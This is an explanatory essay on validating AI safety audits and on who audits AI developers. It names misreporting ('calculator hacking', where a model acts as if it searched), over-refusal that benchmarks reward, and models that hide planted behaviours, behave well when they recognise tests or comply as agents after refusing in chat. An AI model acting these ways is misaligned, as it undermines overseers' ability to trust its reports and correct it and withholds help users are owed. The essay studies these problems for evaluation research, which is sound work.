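The second premise is plausible for simple faults. If a classifier's blocking threshold is far too high, it lets through the same replies whether someone set the threshold by mistake or on purpose, so a test based only on the replies will catch both faults or neither. The premise is harder to defend for language models, because the training that plants a behaviour also changes other things about the model.

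### Planted faults that are too easy to find

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, a term from biology. *On model organisms 1*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares some of them to animals in which biologists disable a gene to study the disease this causes and diseases that look similar. Whether a test that catches a planted fault would also catch a real one depends on whether the two look similar enough.

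*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that catching planted failures shows that real ones would be caught. The researchers compared 33 models with planted behaviours to the models they came from. They ran each pair on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the planted behaviour and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. This difference often revealed what the model had been trained to learn. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it corresponded to words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced text about cake baking.

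An agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the planted models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many prompts. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. A developer could therefore conclude from planted models that a tool finds nine out of ten hidden behaviours, when it might find hardly any that were by-products of ordinary training.

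Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so a constant shift towards that subject improved the model's score in training. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, none of their agents could reliably name even the general subject, but in some models the added text also weakened the planted behaviour.

Traces can also show up in what a model writes. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, examined AuditBench's Qwen models that had learned their behaviours from documents about the fictional PRISM-4. Of 18,584 texts these models wrote without any instruction to act as PRISM-4, 15.2 percent mentioned it or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such texts, 41 percent had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if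 it were a documented fact. That makes roughly 3 percent of all the texts:

0.152 × 0.41 × 0.5 ≈ 3.1%

If the leaks are spread evenly, an auditor who reads 100 texts on random subjects has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one that reveals the planted behaviour, but a real fault doesn't come with documents that describe it.

Replies to the note disputed some of its other evidence, such as lower scores on general tests, and a member of the AuditBench team noted that the main results used the Llama models. But one of the critics agreed that the planted behaviours are more conspicuous than they should be in a test of auditors. Another group of researchers replied that they had turned the leaks into a tool, which has the model write many texts and picks out those that a trusted reference model would have been least likely to write. They said that in their unpublished results, an auditor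 with this tool found 73 percent of AuditBench's behaviours, more than with any other tool so far. They warned that a future deceptive model would not leak in this way, so a high score could mislead people about the tool.

### Planted faults that are too hard to find

Planting a failure can also make it harder to find than a real one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that another team had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. The training had rewarded one-word answers, and some of the models no longer gave any reason when asked to explain a decision. An auditor would learn nothing from questioning such a model, but only because training had damaged its ability to explain itself, not because it had successfully concealed the rule.

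Wang and colleagues retrained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse replies. This did less damage. They then tried nine tools for finding the rules. The logit lens, which translates a model's activations into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. These are correlations in small models, so they don't prove that the damage hid the behaviours. Still, a developer could reject a useful tool because somebody had planted the faults badly.

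Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking a planted model before using it. The behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and not otherwise, and the model should know as much and converse as well as the original. Its reasoning and activations should also not give it away on unrelated tasks. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured whether the behaviour was present, but none had reported all of the other checks. For models that fail, they suggest blending the trained weights with the original ones:

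blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A lower q makes the model more natural but weakens the planted behaviour.

Some researchers deliberately make planted faults hard to find. *Three types of model organism*, another LessWrong essay, calls models with such faults worst-case models and includes AuditBench's among them. The researchers hope these models are strictly harder to deal with than any real model, so that a method that works on them will also work on real ones. This would make the second premise easier to satisfy, because planted faults would not have to resemble real ones, only be at least as hard to find.

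A fault can be hard to find by one method and easy by another. AuditBench's models learned not to confess when questioned, yet some of them mention PRISM-4 without being asked. They may be harder to detect than a real case through questioning, but are probably easier to detect when the auditor lets them write freely. To rely on a worst-case model, testers need to show that it is at least as hard to detect as a real fault by the method they use.

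### Testers who know there is something to find

Testers may also search differently when they know that someone has planted a fault. Suppose auditors who know about it keep looking for 40 hours and find it 90 percent of the time. In a routine audit, they stop after ten hours if they have found nothing. If every hour brings the same chance of success, their detection rate in the routine audit is:

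1 − 0.1^(10/40) ≈ 44%

The rate is less than half as high, even though the auditors and the fault are the same. AuditBench's success rates may be too high for the same reason. A developer can reduce this error by planting faults in ordinary audits without announcing which audits contain them.

### Varying how the faults are planted

One reply to these objections is to plant faults in many different ways. A tool that relies on traces left by one training method will then fail on models trained with another. Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they trained AuditBench's models for this reason.

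In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method used to plant a quirk in a model affects how easily it is caught. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points. Otherwise, a model might have been easier to catch simply because it showed the quirk more often.

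The ease of detection still varied widely among the 61 models, and the ranking of the training methods by ease of detection changed with the quirk, the detection tool and the underlying model. Mixing the quirk into the model's original preference training, where it made up less than 2.5 percent of the data, often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. Distillation, in which a clean model learned from texts written by a model with the quirk, usually made it harder still. A forum summary of an earlier version, also called *The Model Organism Lottery*, adds that mixing in unrelated data did not consistently hide the quirks, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found. It recommends using models made with many training methods and not relying on the result from any single model.

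Variety helps, but it leaves two problems. The first is that the relevant sample size is closer to the number of planting methods than to the number of models. If a tool succeeded on all seven methods, the calculation used earlier for ten planted faults would give:

0.05^(1/7) ≈ 65%

The tool might therefore work for only about 65 percent of the ways a fault can arise. Even that estimate holds only if the seven methods are a random sample of those ways. The second problem is that they aren't, because researchers chose methods they knew how to carry out. Real faults may come from flawed training environments or from interactions nobody has thought of. Szablewski and colleagues expect even their most realistic method to give significantly different results from fully realistic training, and their models had only about a billion parameters.

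Planted faults can be useful even if their detection rate doesn't carry over to real faults. In an auditing game at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report that methods developed during this earlier game informed the company's later audits of its products. This supports using planted faults to develop methods, but it provides little evidence about what share of real faults those methods catch.

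### Faults that appear only under a rare trigger

The third premise fails if a fault stays inactive during the test. For example, a model might write sound code unless a file contains a particular company's name. The model follows the same rule in testing and in use, but the test never includes that name.

Testers' chance of meeting a trigger depends mainly on how common it is. The quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery* appear whenever a conversation turns to baking, food or the military. If 1 percent of prompts concern food, 500 random prompts have a 99 percent chance of including at least one. For a trigger that occurs once in a million prompts, the chance is 0.05 percent. Catching faults with common triggers is therefore almost no evidence that testers would catch faults with rare ones.

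The engineer can also plant faults with rare triggers, like the change in indentation that served as Oak's password in the sandbagging game. She can confirm that such a fault works because she knows its trigger, but nobody knows a real fault's trigger in advance. Tools that read activations might find a fault without its trigger. Minder and colleagues detected planted behaviours this way on text that didn't trigger them, but they relied on traces left by narrow training, which a real fault may not have.

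### Models that recognise the test

If a model recognises a test and behaves well because of it, the third premise can be false even when the test includes every relevant situation. An engineer could plant a fault that imitates this by training a model to misbehave except when the prompt says "You are being monitored". If the testers catch it, they have shown that they can avoid or remove that one cue, but a more capable model may recognise a test from many cues at once.

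*Deployment Awareness*, an online essay, argues that evaluation awareness is less dangerous than it seems and considers a model that recognises most tests but not all. Suppose the model recognises 99 percent of tests and misbehaves in 10 percent of the rest. It then misbehaves in one run in a thousand on average, so 1,000 independent runs have a 63 percent chance of exposing it. Testing could therefore still work if any single failure is treated as serious. But extra runs don't help if the only tests the model fails to recognise involve harmless tasks, or if it misbehaves only when it has strong evidence that it is in real use.

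### Failures found later and agreement between tests

Planted faults alone cannot establish the second and third premises, so developers need other evidence. If they use real failures discovered later, they don't have to show that the failures resemble real ones. For example, when Anthropic replayed its cyber incidents, it learned that its offline monitor would probably have missed the most serious one. Few planted faults would have included the misleading reasoning that caused the miss.

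Evidence from known failures can mislead because people discover some failures more easily than others. Suppose a developer tries a new test on an old system with 40 obvious failures and 60 subtle ones. The test catches 90 percent of the obvious failures and 20 percent of the subtle ones, or 48 of the 100. If users have reported 30 obvious failures and only three subtle ones, the test will catch about 28 of those 33. The developer would estimate a detection rate of 84 percent when the true rate is 48 percent.

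Developers can check whether independently built tests agree even when they have no known failures to test on. But agreement is weak evidence when the tests share a flaw. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, for example, both reward a model for refusing everything. Disagreement is often more useful, since at least one of the tests must be wrong.

### Forecasts that a developer can check after release

A developer can also use a test to predict how often a model will misbehave in use, then release the model and compare the prediction with what happens. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for OpenAI's own models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds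 of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with those from an older OpenAI test made up of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. Among kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. The older test did so 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The older test covers only forbidden content. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84 percent of the time.

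The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a correlation can be high simply because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A harder test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not overall. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

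The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release. They found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The third premise can therefore fail even if the model does not detect that it is in a test.

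Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, also provides a small check against a real failure. The researchers later showed that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. They call this limited evidence because it covers only one, fairly common behaviour.

The simulated conversations were also harder to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues showed complete records to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

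The study has several limitations. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but used software they had updated after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier models were all retrospective. The data excluded business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files. Because the same grader produced both the forecast and the result, comparing them can't reveal the grader's errors. If the grader misses half of all cases, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 may match a measured rate of 10 when the true rate is 20.

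The simulation, like any random sample of this size, is too small to catch rare failures. It also reuses old conversations, so it may not show what a model will do with tools that earlier models never had. Williams and colleagues made some progress on simulating agents by having another model imitate the tools. When that model had the original records and code, a model comparing the simulated runs with real ones could do no better than guess.

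Outsiders can try a weaker version of this exercise with public data. When the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64 percent of cases.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

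A test can catch every planted failure and predict its own later results, and still not measure what people use it to measure. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, illustrate this with a personality questionnaire. If it measures extraversion, people who score high on it must also behave in a more extraverted way in real life.

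A safety benchmark that only counts refusals of 500 harmful requests lacks construct validity, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Planted failures might not expose this problem. If an engineer plants ten models that comply with harmful requests, the benchmark will catch all ten, because it counts refusals and all ten models refuse less often.

She would learn more by including a model that refuses everything, and 500 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The results might look like this:

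| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 100 percent | 0 | 50 percent |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 percent | 50 percent |
| Distinguishes the two | 95 percent | 92 percent | 93.5 percent |

The first model would rank above the third if only the harmful requests were counted. The third model ranks first on the average, which gives the other two no credit for always doing the same thing. A developer should still report both columns, because the average counts refusing a student and helping an attacker as equally bad.

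The improved benchmark measures how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones in a chat. Whether that amounts to safety depends on how people will use the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. An agent in the real situation receives a long stream of emails, files and messages, and the important fact may not be explicit in any of them. It chooses its own actions instead of picking from a list, and its earlier steps affect the later ones. Its software may also give it a memory and prompt it to plan.

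Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. In another experiment, standard safety training made a badly behaved model act well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They call this evidence preliminary and say that nobody yet knows how much behavior generally differs between the two settings. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on alignment tests in general in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*.

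A developer who sells an AI assistant as an agent needs to test the agent with its tools and memory, not only the model's replies. Even then, the result may not cover every product built on the model, because other companies can connect it to tools and software the developer has never seen.

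## Who checks the auditors

Suppose the developer in the running example hires an outside firm to test its classifier, and the firm reports that the classifier passed. The firm may have made a mistake, or it may have been lenient because it wants another contract. Most readers of the report can't repeat the test because they don't have the 500 requests or access to the unprotected assistant, so they need some other reason to trust the firm.

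### Five kinds of auditor

The people who audit AI systems differ in who pays them, what they may see and whether they may publish criticism:

| | Who pays | What they may see | Whether they may publish criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal testers | The developer | Almost everything | Only if the developer agrees |
| Contracted evaluators | The developer or the evaluator's donors | The models and documents covered by the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
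| Embedded evaluators | The developer or the evaluator's donors | At most, roughly what an employee sees | Some need approval, others accept only redactions |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | What developers agree to provide | Yes, within their agreements |
| Licensed auditors | Not settled | What the law entitles them to see | As far as the law allows |

Internal testers know the system best, but the company decides who does the work and what becomes public. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Outsiders have little way to check which description is right.

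Contracted evaluators see what the company shares with them. OpenAI has given such evaluators early versions of models, selected results of its own tests, models with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, direct access to the chain of thought. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

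Embedded evaluators work inside the company they evaluate. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch models develop during training, follow deployment decisions and speak directly to employees. Someone with that access might have noticed that the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms never raised an alarm.

Government institutes may depend on the developer's cooperation, though not on its fees. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the US and UK institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The US institute had access through a voluntary agreement with Anthropic. The two institutes reported publicly that jailbreaks had produced answers the safeguards should have prevented.

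Under a licensing system, auditors would need the state's permission to work and could lose it. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed such a system in June 2025, in which the government would license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria.

### Why publication rights matter

A developer that controls publication can make weak evidence look strong without altering a single report. Suppose it hires three evaluators to test the same classifier. Each has a detection rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, their errors are independent, and the developer publishes only the passes. All three will fail a defective classifier with probability 0.6³, or about 22 percent, so the developer will have at least one pass to publish 78 percent of the time. If 10 percent of classifiers are defective:

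P(defect | published pass) = (0.10 × 0.784) / (0.10 × 0.784 + 0.90 × 0.9999) ≈ 8.0%

A single pass from an evaluator who would have published either result lowers the chance of a defect to 4.5 percent. If all three evaluators had to publish, a defective classifier would receive at least one failing report 94 percent of the time. A developer that publishes only the passing reports isn't necessarily dishonest, since it may sincerely believe that the failing ones are wrong.

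### Ways to check an auditor's work

The simplest check is for a second person to regrade some of the replies from the transcripts and redo the calculations. If the auditor graded ten of the 500 replies wrongly, a random sample of 50 has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one error. But this check won't show whether the auditor tested an outdated classifier or left out requests in Portuguese, because the records come from the same flawed test.

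The Frontier Model Forum lists replication and reviews of methods among the ways outsiders can confirm a developer's own assessment. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's study of graded chains of thought are broadly of this kind. But checks on the outside auditors themselves are harder to find. When an auditor's evidence is confidential, other researchers can't repeat its analysis.

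A second team can also test the same claim blind, without knowing the first team's methods or results. This can expose a bad set-up, unless both teams make the same mistakes. The nearest public example is from August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Each company knew whose models it was testing, and the exercise was not a repeat of an outside audit. A blind repeat of an embedded evaluator's work still appears to be only an idea.

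Hidden cases with known answers test an auditor directly. Medical laboratories already receive samples whose contents an outside body knows, and an AI auditor could similarly receive a few defective classifiers among its ordinary work. An auditor that detects 60 percent of defective classifiers would approve five out of five only about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵). Five cases are therefore enough to expose an auditor that approves nearly everything, but far too few to distinguish a detection rate of 60 percent from one of 80 percent. Researchers have tried this in auditing games, where the teams knew they were taking part in an exercise, but there is no public sign that anyone has tried it during a real audit.

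Some auditors already publish their procedures. For example, METR explained how it scored cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, which let readers see how much the result depended on one rule. Publication doesn't help readers check the parts an auditor can't disclose, which often include the test cases.

Under accreditation, an outside body decides who is competent and independent enough to audit, and can withdraw its approval. AI has no established accreditation scheme, though California has passed laws that could lead to one. An accrediting body could test auditors on cases whose answers it knows but keeps hidden from them. If it checked only qualifications and paperwork, it would not learn how often an auditor misses a fault.

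### What Anthropic gave its evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The negotiations that followed were difficult. Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

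Anthropic announced its terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

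Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less, under a system of three tiers that Anthropic is still developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (SecureBio) | One narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
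| 2 | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, which disclosed the eleven-month gap in the company's biological classifiers. SecureBio specializes in this risk but needs Anthropic's permission to publish its criticism. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

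### What OpenAI gave its evaluators

OpenAI had tried a smaller version during the summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents between July 21 and August 11. The two researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities.

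OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers couldn't independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

The main programme followed on November 16, when OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

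- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish findings.

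Transluce's project comes closest to checking the tests themselves. Depending on the project, the evaluators can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, six Apollo specialists will examine agreed claims about particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes to support them. Readers may therefore learn that Apollo found a problem without being able to judge how serious it is.

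Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argues that the programme falls short of that promise. Only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, she says, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee can't use this route to raise a concern in confidence.

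OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement tied the programme to a different and much weaker commitment, the White House accord of September.

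### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers between the pledge and the programme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes the company's first statement, from October 1, which said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Some of the alleged violations involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

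Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, linked their dismissals to such contacts. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

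Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and he denies leaking any (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In their open letter, the three researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

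The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed the inbox for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports the researchers' claim that she told an executive when she opened a sensitive message by accident. The researchers also say they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and top executives.

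OpenAI rejects this account. In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say the investigation uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. They deny that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns and say OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for that. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

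The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, the researchers describe reasons they were given in conversation, and METR declined to comment. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders hadn't seen the investigation either.

The three feared that OpenAI would use the case as a pretext to stop working with outside evaluators. It didn't. METR was among the four organisations it chose in November. They also warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Such fear would weaken an audit even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because auditors rely on employees to tell them where to look.

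### The White House accord, state laws and standards

On September 29, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House that encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord leaves open who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and who receives the auditor's reports, so a company could honour it with a small, confidential contract.

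California went further in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills since August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. A registry can help people find auditors and hold them to account, but being listed is not evidence that an auditor catches faults.

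The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, includes independent verification organisations. OpenAI supports this part of the bill and would prefer federal requirements to state ones. Fathom helped to draft it, and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, auditors could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

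Evaluators have written the nearest thing to common standards. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories call for evaluators to keep full editorial control. They say no AI company should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. They also want each company to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators, in turn, should disclose their methods and the terms of their access.

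AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing standards, takes a different approach. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper discussed in the first section and led by AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, proposes a scale of assurance levels. The levels run from audits of limited duration to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Knowing the level would let readers tell a brief review from a deep one, even if both ended in a pass. Both the Forum's conditions and AVERI's levels are proposals that no company has to follow.

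Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed setting up their own organisation to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

### Who should pay

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid offending that company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable audit. *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, from Tom's Hardware, mentions critics who see a parallel with conflicts of interest in accounting and want the state to regulate AI companies instead.

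METR avoids the problem by taking no money from AI companies. It relies on individuals, foundations and public bodies for funding, and CNBC reports that it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. In August, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It still depends on AI companies for access, and a company that dislikes its findings can refuse access next time.

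Donors may also be unable to pay for all the work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to test whether models can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, and compete for it with the governments of Russia and North Korea.

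Anthropic has chosen to pay Accenture, a consulting firm, directly because it considers the work urgent. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic admitted when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. All developers would contribute to a pooled fund, and somebody else could choose the auditor, so the auditor would not lose its next job over one unfavourable report.

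Accenture is less vulnerable than a small firm because it is large enough not to depend on one client. But it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Whether it would meet the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions depends on how much of its other business involves Anthropic.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification could also make insurance against AI disasters possible, since insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment of the risk. Insurers would lose money if an audit wrongly passed an unsafe system, so they would have a reason to pay for strict audits.

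### How much auditors should see

Developers have serious reasons for limiting evaluators' access. An evaluator that works with competing companies could carry secrets from one to another, and details of safety work could help malicious users. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one of which involved the theft of an access key for public models. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but they might have tried harder if they had known that METR held a developer's secrets.

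The evaluators answer that they may need the protected information. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to counter evaluation awareness. Architecture, which Anthropic withholds from METR, can matter too. A model designed to do much of its reasoning without writing it down would be harder to monitor, and an evaluator who can't see the design may not know how much reasoning is missing from the transcripts. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the safety question justifies it.

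Some limits protect secrets while doing little harm to the audit. METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on different projects. Company devices and supervised visits make secrets harder to copy. Limits on which employees an auditor may interview do more damage, because the company can steer the auditor away from people who know about a fault. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to be open about redactions and limits on access.
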